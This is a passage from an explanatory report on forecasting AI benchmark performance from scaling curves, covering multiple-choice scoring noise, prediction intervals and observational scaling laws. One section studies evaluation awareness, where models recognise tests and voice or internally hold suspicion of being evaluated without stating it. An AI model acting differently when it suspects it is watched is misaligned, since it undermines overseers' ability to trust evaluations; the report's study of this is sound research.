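Multiple-choice tests have an additional problem, which is that scoring them weakens the correlation between a model's results and its training compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They used five open model families and twelve benchmarks, and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score. At the start, the log-probability of the right answer tracked compute closely. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Only 40% had a correlation that high after the next step, which divides the probability of the right answer by the total for all the options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

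Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to extrapolate because it also depends on the probability that models place on the wrong options. Suppose a question has four options and a model gives the right one 40%. If it spreads the other 60% evenly, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 60% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The probabilities on the right and wrong options both tend to rise with compute, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

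Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this noise, because a shift between wrong options changes the mark only if one of them has enough probability to compete with the right answer. The Brier score, a continuous measure that smoothed away some of the jumps in the 2023 paper, doesn't remove it either. It can make a curve look less abrupt without making it easier to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting every wrong option on every question separately, but they have not shown that this works.

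### How large the errors have been

In a 2024 Epoch AI study, David Owen measured how accurately scores on ordinary benchmarks can be extrapolated. Owen placed 36 models from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, on one scaled-compute axis, then fitted an S-curve to the weaker models' scores and compared it with the stronger models' scores. When the curve was extrapolated across one order of magnitude of compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

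Near a score of 50% on Heron's logit line, an error of 6 points corresponds to a 1.8-fold difference in compute, or five months of growth if the compute used in closed training runs grows fourfold a year. An error of 18 points corresponds to a more than fivefold difference, or about 15 months.

Errors on individual tasks varied widely around the average. Owen could predict over half of the tasks with less than 10% error but was far off on some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. Errors grew with the distance of the extrapolation. Forecasts also required some existing progress on a task, since low scores alone gave little indication of when performance would rise steeply.

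Owen also forecast that models would reach 80% on BIG-Bench, about human level, near 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of getting there by 5 × 10²⁶. This was a demanding target at the time. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes BIG-Bench Hard as 23 tasks on which the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater. By February 2025 the best models had near-perfect scores on many of those tasks, and Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) published a replacement, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*.

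Without the closed models' training compute, it is hard to tell whether they crossed 80% before or after 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They almost certainly crossed it before 5 × 10²⁶, because McCandlish put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶. The crossing therefore probably fell within the forecast's range, though that range is wide. Pre-training compute may not explain the whole rise, either. On the replacement benchmark, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8%, while the best model specialised for reasoning averaged 44.8%. A curve fitted to pre-training compute could not have predicted that gap.

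Results for single tasks are less encouraging. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend. A task counted as predictable only if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task with a steep S-curve counted as irregular. Other methods might therefore predict some of the remaining 61%.

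They also found that the same task could behave differently across studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean trend in another, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in the second set because those models covered too narrow a range of loss.

Some irregular results may come from badly tuned small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted loss curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and found no scaling law when it tried only four combinations of training settings (such as the learning rate) per size, but an accurate one when it tried 256. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings, with the share that came close to the best loss rising from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The problem should therefore be milder in families like Qwen3, whose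 smallest model has 600 million parameters.

### Finding a signal before the score moves

Forecasts are most valuable for abilities that no open model has yet, but open models score near chance on ordinary tests of those abilities. Researchers can use open weights to look for weaker signs of progress.

The simplest approach is to give the model many more attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers to each problem until one or two passed, up to about 100,000 attempts, and divided passes by attempts to get the success rate. Small models that would score zero on a normal test had success rates of around 0.001%, and these rates rose steadily with size. From smaller models, they predicted the score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to within 0.05%. This was a short extrapolation,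 since the series included a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On some tasks, success rates rose faster than the standard formula allows, so a forecast based on it would have predicted the improvement too late.

Repeated sampling needs an automatic way to check answers, and it fails on multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone produces passes.

Snell and colleagues instead fine-tuned weak models on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to improve at a higher loss than models without this training, and more examples raise that loss further. They modelled the score as flat until loss falls to a point E, then rising in a straight line as loss falls further. They fitted E = k(log D)^α + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Using only checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, they predicted the loss at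 which larger models start to improve to within 0.1 on all four benchmarks they tried.

The researchers measured how much warning the method gives by holding back the later checkpoints. On MMLU, it worked from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for the grammar test CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. If training compute grows fourfold a year, these leads amount to between six months and just over a year. But the lead is measured from the model that researchers can fine-tune, so even a 4.3-fold lead from Qwen3-32B would fall short of a closed model trained with seven times its compute.

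Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a harder case, the APPS programming benchmark, where Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that performance would take off at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to test this. They warn that fine-tuning may help less with agent tasks, which combine many skills.

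Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, run an expert's solution through a model and record how well it predicts each token, without asking it to solve the problem. The theory is that a model may recognise a good next step before it can find one. They tested this on 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks, including olympiad programming and graduate-level science. A combination of these statistics ranked the models much as their real scores did, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. This result covers only the models' order, not their scores. In a separate test on training runs, their measures extrapolated accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute with about half the error of existing methods.

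| Study | What the researchers predicted | How far ahead in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | BIG-Bench Hard as a whole | 10-fold | 6 points |
| Epoch AI | Single BIG-Bench tasks | 10-fold | 18 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7-fold | 2.0 points |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | 66 tasks, later in the same run | Up to 5-fold | 2.0 points |
| Hu and colleagues | HumanEval score of one model | 2.6-fold at most | 0.05% |
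| Snell and colleagues | Loss at which scores take off | 1.9- to 4.3-fold | Under 0.1 units of loss |
| Patel and colleagues | Accuracy later in training | 18-fold | About half that of other methods |

OpenAI extrapolated much further with GPT-4. Krajewski and colleagues note that it predicted the model's average log pass rate on HumanEval from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI had trained the small models itself for this purpose, and larger models still did worse on some individual problems.

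### Choosing a capability to extrapolate

Distance from chance matters most, because scores close to chance contain little information. On a test with four options, guessing gives 25%. Krajewski and colleagues correct for this with Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random), which turns a raw score of 30% into 6.7%. If that raw score is uncertain by 2 points either way, the logit of Q′ has a range of 0.9, which is as much as Heron gains from about eight times the compute. Around a raw score of 62.5%, the same uncertainty is equivalent to less than a doubling of compute. Krajewski and colleagues leave out runs that score less than 5 points above chance, which can remove half the data in a family of four or five sizes.

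The maximum achievable score may also be below 100%, since many benchmarks contain wrong or ambiguous questions. If a tenth of Heron's repair tasks were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 90%. Refitting the logit line with that ceiling moves the 80% crossing from 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which delays it by about nine months. Forecasts are safer for thresholds well below the ceiling, where its exact value matters less.

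Averaging over many tasks makes a curve smoother, because the tasks improve sharply at different scales. This probably explains much of the difference between Owen's 6 points and 18. But the average can't be used to predict when a particular task will improve, so a good forecast of BIG-Bench Hard is of little use for forecasting one dangerous skill. It is better to test that skill on many problems of graded difficulty. Hu and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each problem and then averaged the predictions, because a small model may already solve the easy problems while it almost never solves the hard ones.

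The best tasks for extrapolation are open-ended, with short answers that a program can check, because guessing earns no credit and repeated sampling can detect very low success rates. Long answers that must be entirely correct produce steeper curves, and multiple-choice questions add noise from the wrong options. If only a multiple-choice test is available, the log-probability of the right answer is easier to extrapolate than accuracy, but it is not enough by itself to predict when accuracy will reach 80%.

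Program repair, the ability in the Heron example, is a fairly good candidate for extrapolation by these standards. A test suite can check each repair, guessing doesn't work, and even the smallest model succeeds 10% of the time. The main weakness is that the 80% threshold lies far beyond the largest Heron model, by a factor of 67 on the logit line and nearly 700 on the power law. The longest extrapolation in the table covers only a factor of 18.

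## What three to eight points can show

Heron's four scores lie very close to the fitted line, with an R² of 0.99, but a forecast from four points is still very uncertain. Given their scatter, the 80% crossing could come anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 5.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which puts the date between December 2026 and May 2030. Even this range holds only if a straight line in logits is the right curve and the closed system behaves like another member of the Heron family.

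### The interval around a fitted line

Linear regression has a standard formula for this uncertainty. For each of n model sizes, let x be the base-10 logarithm of compute and y the logit of the score. If the fitted line gives ŷ₀ at the target compute x₀, the 95% prediction interval for a new model's logit is

ŷ₀ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sₓₓ)

The residual scatter s measures how far the points lie from the line. Its square, s², is the sum of the squared vertical distances divided by n − 2. x̄ is the average of the x values, and Sₓₓ is the sum of their squared distances from that average, so it is large when the sizes cover a wide range. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. It is 1.96 for a very large number of points and rises steeply when there are only a few. Under the root, the 1 represents the new model's own scatter, 1/n the uncertainty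 about the line's height, and the last term the uncertainty about its slope.

Suppose a researcher tests four models whose training compute is evenly spaced on a log scale from 10^22.5 to 10^24 FLOP. The residual scatter is 0.2 logits, about 5 percentage points near a score of 50%, and the fitted line predicts 50% at 10^26 FLOP. Here x̄ is 23.25 and Sₓₓ is 1.25, so the root is √(1 + 0.25 + 6.05) = 2.70. The largest term, 6.05, reflects uncertainty in the slope. With t = 4.30, the interval extends 4.30 × 0.2 × 2.70 = 2.3 logits either way, from a score of 9% to 91%.

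If the family has eight sizes at the same spacing, reaching down to 10^20.5 FLOP, the root falls to √(1 + 0.125 + 1.34) = 1.57 and t falls to 2.45. The interval is then 0.77 logits either way, or 32% to 68%. The range of sizes matters as well as their number, since eight sizes between 10^22.5 and 10^24 would give a wider interval of 25% to 75%.

Four points produce a wide interval in large part because they estimate the scatter poorly. An estimate of 0.2 from four points is compatible with a true scatter anywhere from 0.1 to about 1.3. If the researcher knew from other evidence that the scatter was 0.2, the multiplier would be 1.96 instead of 4.30, and the interval would shrink from 9–91% to 26–74%.

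Forecasters usually want to know the compute at which a score reaches the threshold. The uncertainty in that compute is roughly the half-width of the prediction interval divided by the slope. If the score gains one logit per tenfold increase in compute, close to Heron's 0.98, a half-width of 0.77 logits becomes 0.77 orders of magnitude, or about sixfold either way. The exact range includes every value of compute at which the prediction interval contains the threshold. This range is lopsided because the prediction interval widens further from the data.

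| Sizes | Smallest model (FLOP) | Multiplier t | 95% interval for the score at 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute at which the score could reach 50% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10²³ | 12.7 | 0% to 100% | Anywhere |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10²² | 4.30 | 9% to 91% | 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10³⁵ |
| 5 | 10²² | 3.18 | 20% to 80% | 8.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 2.78 | 26% to 74% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
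| 8 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.45 | 32% to 68% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ to 7.4 × 10²⁶ |

Every row uses a largest model of 10²⁴ FLOP, a scatter of 0.2 and a slope of one logit per tenfold increase in compute. The formula gives an absurd upper limit for four sizes. With a slope below 0.77, there would be no upper limit, because the four points could not rule out a flat line. With eight sizes and training compute growing fourfold a year, the crossing could come anywhere from 14 months before the central forecast to 17 months after it.

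Heron does better than the four-size example because its scatter is only 0.09 logits. Its predicted score at 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 80%, with an interval from 61% to 91%.

Leaving out one model at a time, a common check on a fit like this, understates the uncertainty here. Depending on which Heron model the researcher drops, the crossing falls between 2.0 × 10²⁶ and 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range of a little more than a factor of two, but the prediction interval covers a factor of more than 100.

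### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses only the residuals. It assumes that the scatter is the same at every size, that errors are independent across points, and that the forecaster chose the curve before seeing the data. Sweeps of open models usually violate all three assumptions.

Some scatter comes from the test itself, because a different set of questions would have produced slightly different scores. For a model with a true score of p on m questions, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/m), which in logits is 1/√(m·p(1−p)). On a test of 200 questions:

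| True score | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.71 |

If Heron's repair test had 200 tasks, question sampling alone should produce a scatter of about 0.18 logits, twice the 0.09 estimated from the four points. Four points would show so little scatter by chance about a quarter of the time, so the two figures are compatible, but the researcher should not rely on the 0.09. Using 0.18 in the formula, with a multiplier of 1.96 because the number of questions determines this part of the noise, gives an interval of 63% to 90%. This is almost the same as the earlier interval because the large t multiplier roughly offset the underestimated scatter.

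Question noise also reduces the advantage of eight sizes over four. In the worked example, a model at 10^20.5 FLOP would have a true score of 0.4%. On 200 questions it would get 0.8 right on average and score zero 44% of the time. The logit of zero is minus infinity, so the researcher would have to drop the model or invent a value for it. Keeping the noise at 0.2 logits for a model that weak would take more than 6,000 questions. The researcher can avoid the infinite logit by fitting the curve to the counts of right and wrong answers (a binomial regression), which gives weak models appropriately little weight. The resulting interval is wider than 32% to 68%.

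*CroissantMiner* provides a real sweep with error bars. *CroissantMiner* (2026) tests how well models extract structured descriptions of datasets from research papers, and includes Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all scored on the same 66 papers. The overall score rises steadily, from 0.376 to 0.431, 0.482 and 0.528. The score on the short, constrained fields goes 0.586, 0.577, 0.659, 0.615. Applying the prediction formula to both, for an imaginary Qwen3 model ten times the size of the largest, gives very different results:

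| Score | Residual scatter (logits) | Forecast at 320 billion parameters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.04 | 70% | 61% to 77% |
| Constrained fields | 0.16 | 68% | 27% to 92% |

The central forecasts are nearly equal, but only the forecast of the overall score is useful. The scatter in that score roughly matches the study's error bars (0.04 to 0.05 logits), so there is little sign of anything beyond sampling noise. Almost all of the improvement comes from the long free-text fields, so a forecaster would learn little about the constrained fields from the smooth overall curve.

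More questions reduce sampling noise but not variation between training runs, which Zhao and colleagues found can be very large for some abilities. When this variation is similar at every model size, it appears in the residuals, so the formula accounts for it as far as two degrees of freedom allow. The formula doesn't account for variation concentrated around the size at which an ability appears, which is often the range the forecaster is studying.

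Choosing the curve after seeing the points is harder to correct for. A researcher can try raw or scaled compute, a logit line or a power law, and accuracy or log-probability, and can find a reason to leave out a model that fits poorly. Each choice is defensible, but the formula for the interval doesn't account for the other choices the researcher could have made. For Heron, switching from the logit line to the power law moved the central date by 20 months. Deciding on the axis and curve in advance would help, as would publishing the forecasts from every reasonable choice, which takes almost no extra work once the tests are done.

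The members of a family also share their data, tokenizer and training recipe, and sometimes a teacher model. If a family's data happen to contain many examples of program repair, every size will benefit. The points will then lie close to a line that is too high for any other developer's models, and the error will not show up in the residuals. The 1 under the root accounts for the variation of a new model within the same family, but the formula doesn't account for differences between families. Eight sizes of Qwen provide only one observation of how families differ. Researchers can add points from other families, but this creates other difficulties.

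### When past gains did not predict the next gain

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, tested how well results from a few model sizes predict results at the next size. It used published results for Gopher, a DeepMind family with up to 280 billion parameters. For each BIG-Bench task, it compared the gain from a small model to the 7-billion-parameter model with the gain from there to the largest. If some tasks improve more with scale than others, tasks with a large first gain should tend to have a large second gain.

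The correlation was about zero, as it was for the tasks that make up MMLU and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. For Google's PaLM, gains from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained 4% of the variation in gains from 62 to 540 billion.

The poster found this puzzling. Real differences between tasks should make the correlation positive, while noise should make it negative, because a lucky score for the middle model inflates the first gain and shrinks the second. The poster thought these effects were unlikely to cancel every time.

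A small model of the situation makes cancellation look less strange. Let each task gain its own steady amount per step, with a standard deviation of τ across tasks, and let each score have an independent error with standard deviation σ. The correlation between successive gains is then

r = (τ² − σ²)/(τ² + 2σ²)

This correlation is 1 with no noise and −0.5 with only noise. It is between −0.1 and 0.2 when τ is about 0.85 to 1.3 times σ, so signal and noise need only be similar in size, not equal, to produce a near-zero correlation. PaLM's 4% corresponds to a correlation of either 0.2 or −0.2. If it was positive, the tasks' real differences were somewhat larger than the noise.

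Scores on individual MMLU tasks were very noisy. One commenter pointed out that many of the tasks have only around 100 questions, and that the paper introducing the benchmark recommends looking at four broad subject groups instead. A score of 25% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.3 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 6 points, which can easily exceed the real gain between two small models.

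Many of the scores were also near chance. MMLU questions have four options, and models with up to about 7 billion parameters barely beat guessing. One commenter tried to predict the largest Chinchilla model's MMLU results from three smaller models and explained 8% of the variance, which the commenter found unsurprising because the smaller models were near chance. Another reader found that the correlation turned negative when both gains came from small Gopher models, as expected if the scores are mostly noise.

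The commenter Gwern argued that the 62 tasks in one comparison amounted to a sample of one because all the results came from the same few models, and that splitting the tasks into single questions would not have enlarged the sample. Gwern also argued that models so close in scale reveal little about a relationship that spans several orders of magnitude, and that percentages distort gains near 0% and 100%.

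The poster answered some of this. Converting the scores to logits left the correlation at zero, as did subtracting a baseline for guessing. The logit scores of Gopher's 400-million- and 7-billion-parameter models also differed by far more than chance would explain. The poster added that noise alone would make the correlation clearly negative.

Both sides could be right if each task follows its own S-curve, with scores rising steeply over a short range of scale. A task that improves sharply between the small and middle models would have little left to gain from the large one, while a task that improves later would show no gain at first. Gains across the two steps would then be poorly correlated even with perfect measurement, and two widely spaced steps would be too coarse to reveal the curves. A year later, Epoch AI similarly concluded from its 36 models that earlier analyses had found performance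 unpredictable because they looked at too few models. Its fits to this longer series predicted performance on individual tasks clearly better than a per-task average did.

Testing three model sizes on a task gives a forecaster about as much information as the LessWrong poster had. It can show that larger models do better, but the difference between the two gains from one size to the next is almost no help in predicting the next gain.

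### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

Small samples are also at the heart of the dispute over evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports a power law across 15 models. Chaudhary and colleagues name ten models besides Qwen: five sizes of Gemma 3, two of Phi-3, two of Llama 3.1, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss. The other five may be the Qwen models, which they excluded from the main analysis. Among the ten, only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, so it provides the only real evidence on how the trend runs within a family.

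The ten models also have very unequal influence on the slope of a straight-line fit on log size, because a model's influence grows with the square of its distance from the average log size. The smallest Gemma 3 model accounts for 43% of the sum of these squares (Sₓₓ), and the 70-billion-parameter Llama for 23%. Two models from different developers therefore supply about two-thirds of the information about the slope, and the fit attributes any other difference between them, such as their training data, to size.

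Chaudhary and colleagues present the law as a tool for quantitative forecasts, but give no exponent, scatter or interval. If the ten points scattered around a straight line by 0.05, the forecast for a trillion-parameter model would be uncertain by roughly 0.17 either way, on a measure that can only run from 0 to 0.5.

Manek sampled families more densely and reported AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random item from one group above a random item from the other.

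| Family | Parameters | Peak AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 0.873, 0.694 |

The test had 400 items, half from evaluations and half from deployment, so each value has a standard error of about 0.025. The drop in Qwen from 3 to 7 billion parameters is about three times what item sampling would typically produce, so it is hard to dismiss as noise. The later recovery is less certain. Gemma 2's fall of 0.17 is more than four times its standard error. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, since there is only one run per size.

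Manek concludes that a simple universal power law does not hold within these families. That seems right, but the Qwen results don't rule out a rising trend. A straight line fitted to the six Qwen points has a slope of −0.01 AUROC per tenfold increase in model size, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.08. At the upper end of that interval, AUROC would rise by about 0.14 between the smallest and largest Qwen models. Six points with this much scatter are too few to distinguish a moderate rise from a moderate fall.

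The two studies overlap less than their titles suggest. Both built their probes from the same 203 prompt pairs and tested them on the same 400 items, but Qwen 2.5 is the only model family they share. Their results for it agree, since an appendix to the Chaudhary study shows that Qwen's scores did not rise with size as expected. The researchers left Qwen out because of these odd results and a suspected leak of test material. According to Manek, the evidence of a leak concerned mathematics tests, not the test in question. Excluding a family for such reasons may be justified, but the choice was made after seeing the data, and the claim of a clear law depends on it.

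They also summarise the probes differently. Chaudhary and colleagues used the distance of AUROC from 0.5, so a layer that ranks the items backwards, with an AUROC of 0.2, counts as a strong signal. Manek used the highest AUROC of any layer, which does not count a backwards ranking as signal. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found AUROC values below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo family. Some of Gemma 2's decline could therefore be a change in the direction of the signal rather than a loss of it. Running both measures on both sets of models would settle this, and it would not be expensive because the weights are public.

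Both studies pick the best layer of each model, which adds another upward bias. At any one layer, a probe with no information would score within about 0.06 of chance 95% of the time on 400 items, but the best of several dozen layers will often be further from chance. Larger models have more layers to choose from, so this bias tends to make scores increase with size. The effect is probably small, because neighbouring layers give similar results.

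The probes may not measure the same thing at every size. In Qwen 2.5, the signal was strongest near the end of the network at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but in the first few layers at 14 and 32 billion. Chaudhary and colleagues likewise found the peak at layer 2 in the largest Qwen and layer 3 in the largest Gemma 3. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the context more abstractly and in earlier layers, but a probe so close to the input may also just pick up differences in wording between the two kinds of prompt. Formatting also affected the results for gpt-oss, where the developer's default chat template gave much higher peaks than two alternatives.

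Like evaluation awareness, the ability to write a user's next message that reacts to the answer just given may not improve steadily with model size. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tested this ability in the Qwen3.5 family, from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, and found no steady rise. On one science question, the 9-billion-parameter model wrote a critical follow-up, while the 27-billion-parameter model repeated the original question word for word. Yet across the same family, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 96.8% on GSM8K and from 23.6% to 86.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Regular scaling on ordinary benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a less familiar property of the same models will scale regularly.

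### What closed models have shown since

Closed models have since provided some direct evidence. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the same 746 transcripts and asked them which came from evaluations.

| Developer | AUROC, from older to newer model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

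The newest model in every closed family was the best at recognising tests. A forecaster who had relied on Chaudhary and colleagues would therefore have predicted the right direction, unlike one who had extended Gemma 2's decline. But the models are compared by release, and their sizes are undisclosed. Anthropic's series starts with Haiku 4.5, from its line of small models, and ends with the larger Opus 4.6, so the improvement could come from size, newer training or both. The comparison supports the claim that newer closed models recognise tests better, but provides little evidence about whether size is the reason.

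The gaps between models are also not much larger than the effects of the method. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on one model, could understate another's AUROC by up to 0.08, which is more than the difference between OpenAI's oldest and newest models. The ranking also changed depending on which model had written the deployment transcripts.

Models rank differently on other measures of awareness. Haiku 4.5 tied for the lowest score when asked directly, but in three sets of extreme scenarios it clearly stated suspicion so often that Anthropic chose not to report full results, according to the system card quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than the company's earlier models. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test in which models control robots, most of the suspicion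 appeared in the reasoning of the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. None appeared in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, though the summaries may have omitted it.

What a model writes can also differ from what its activations suggest. According to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) in *Evaluation Awareness*, 6.5% of Claude Mythos Preview's turns showed only internal signs of suspicion, while about 1% contained an explicit statement. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between stated and internal awareness in six open models, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer. They also compared two model sizes in each of two families. The share of answers with any stated awareness was about 5% in both Qwen3 models, and rose from 3% to 6% between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo models. The largest of the six models, with 49 billion parameters, had the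 lowest share, at 0.2%.

Heidari and colleagues cite the original claim as support for the view that awareness appears to grow with model size, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) states it as fact, four months after Manek's results. The evidence from closed models makes it plausible that awareness grows with capability, but it doesn't supply the missing exponent. Such evidence can't validate a probe-based forecast until a closed developer runs the same probes on several sizes of its own models.

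## Pooling many families into one curve

Testing models from many families would give a forecaster more data points than one size sweep and would show how much families differ. But the forecaster can't simply plot all the families against compute, because some score far higher than others for the compute they use. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scores 31% on MMLU, not far above guessing. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 7B took less than half as much compute and scores 62%.

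Ruan and colleagues therefore replace compute with scores on ordinary benchmarks, which researchers can measure for any model. They call the resulting curves observational scaling laws because they come from existing models rather than models trained for the purpose. The method assumes that a few underlying capabilities determine how well a model does on every task, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. If that is right, the curve relating capabilities to performance on a new task is the same for every family.

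### From a table of scores to a capability axis

Ruan and colleagues started with a table that had one row per model and one column per benchmark. It covered 77 base models (models before instruction tuning) from 21 families. The eight benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, Winogrande and XWinograd. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, while Winogrande and the multilingual XWinograd test whether they can work out what a pronoun refers to.

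They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component explains nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. Apart from a constant, the first is

The first principal component of the benchmark scores is PC1 = 0.55 GSM8K + 0.45 MMLU + 0.38 HellaSwag + 0.35 HumanEval + 0.34 ARC + 0.24 Winogrande + 0.21 XWinograd + 0.08 TruthfulQA.

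Every weight in PC1 is positive, so it works like an overall grade, and the researchers interpret it as general capability. The second component contrasts mathematics and programming with common sense, and the third is mostly programming.

Two equations connect compute to a new task. For model m in family f, with training compute C, component values S and task score Y,

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

logit(Y_m) ≈ β·S_m + α.

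The slope θ and intercept ν in the first equation belong to the family. Nothing in the second equation depends on the family, which is what allows all the models to share one curve. (The full version also allows the score to level off slightly above zero for weak models, but in most of the fits this made no difference.)

The first equation holds well for PC1. In each of the 12 families plotted, PC1 rises linearly with log compute, with R² of at least 0.94. The slopes differ more than fourfold, from 0.13 per tenfold increase in compute for OPT, an early Meta family, to 0.58 for Code Llama. The second component, by contrast, moves in opposite directions with compute in OPT and Llama 2, and hardly changes in Qwen1.5. So families differ in what they gain from extra compute as well as in how efficiently they use it.

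### Measuring capability in another family's compute

The quantity P = β·S + α has no natural unit. To make it easier to read, Ruan and colleagues ask how much compute a reference family would need to reach the same P. They fit P = w log C + b on the reference family alone and solve for compute:

log C̄ = (P − b)/w.

The reference family is Llama 2. One of their fits predicts GSM8K scores when the prompt includes worked examples of step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting). GSM8K itself is left out of the inputs, since it is the target:

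P = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

P = 2.04 log₁₀(C̄ / 10²¹) − 5.53.

Llama 2 70B scores 0.698 on MMLU, 0.673 on ARC, 0.873 on HellaSwag, 0.837 on Winogrande, 0.449 on TruthfulQA, 0.825 on XWinograd and 0.299 on HumanEval. That gives P = 0.42 and a predicted GSM8K score of 60%. The second line turns P into 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 8.4 × 10²³ that Meta actually used, as it should be for a member of the reference family. The same arithmetic for three other models gives:

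| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | P | Predicted GSM8K score | Llama 2 compute for the same P (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 0.42 | 60% | 8.2 × 10²³ |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.40 | 80% | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10²³ | −2.32 | 9% | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.81 | 69% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

By this measure, BLOOM used its compute a tenth as efficiently as Llama 2, and Microsoft's Phi-2 used its compute 56 times as efficiently as Llama 2. A curve fitted to either one's raw compute would be useless for predicting the other's capabilities.

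Phi-2's figure should be discounted somewhat. Microsoft trained it partly on text written by other models, and Ruan and colleagues point out that their compute figures leave out the compute used to generate that text. The multilingual XWinograd test also has a negative weight, so Phi-2's near-chance score on it raises the model's predicted mathematics score. With Llama 2 70B's XWinograd score, Phi-2's reference compute would fall to 5.7 × 10²³. The weights are whatever worked for the models in the fit, so the negative weight doesn't show that multilingual skill harms arithmetic, and the weights become less trustworthy for a model with an unusual profile.

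### How well weak models predicted strong ones

For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of the other 30. Four of the tasks were BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. On the two arithmetic tasks among these, many of the weaker models already had close to perfect scores, so Ruan and colleagues lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value.

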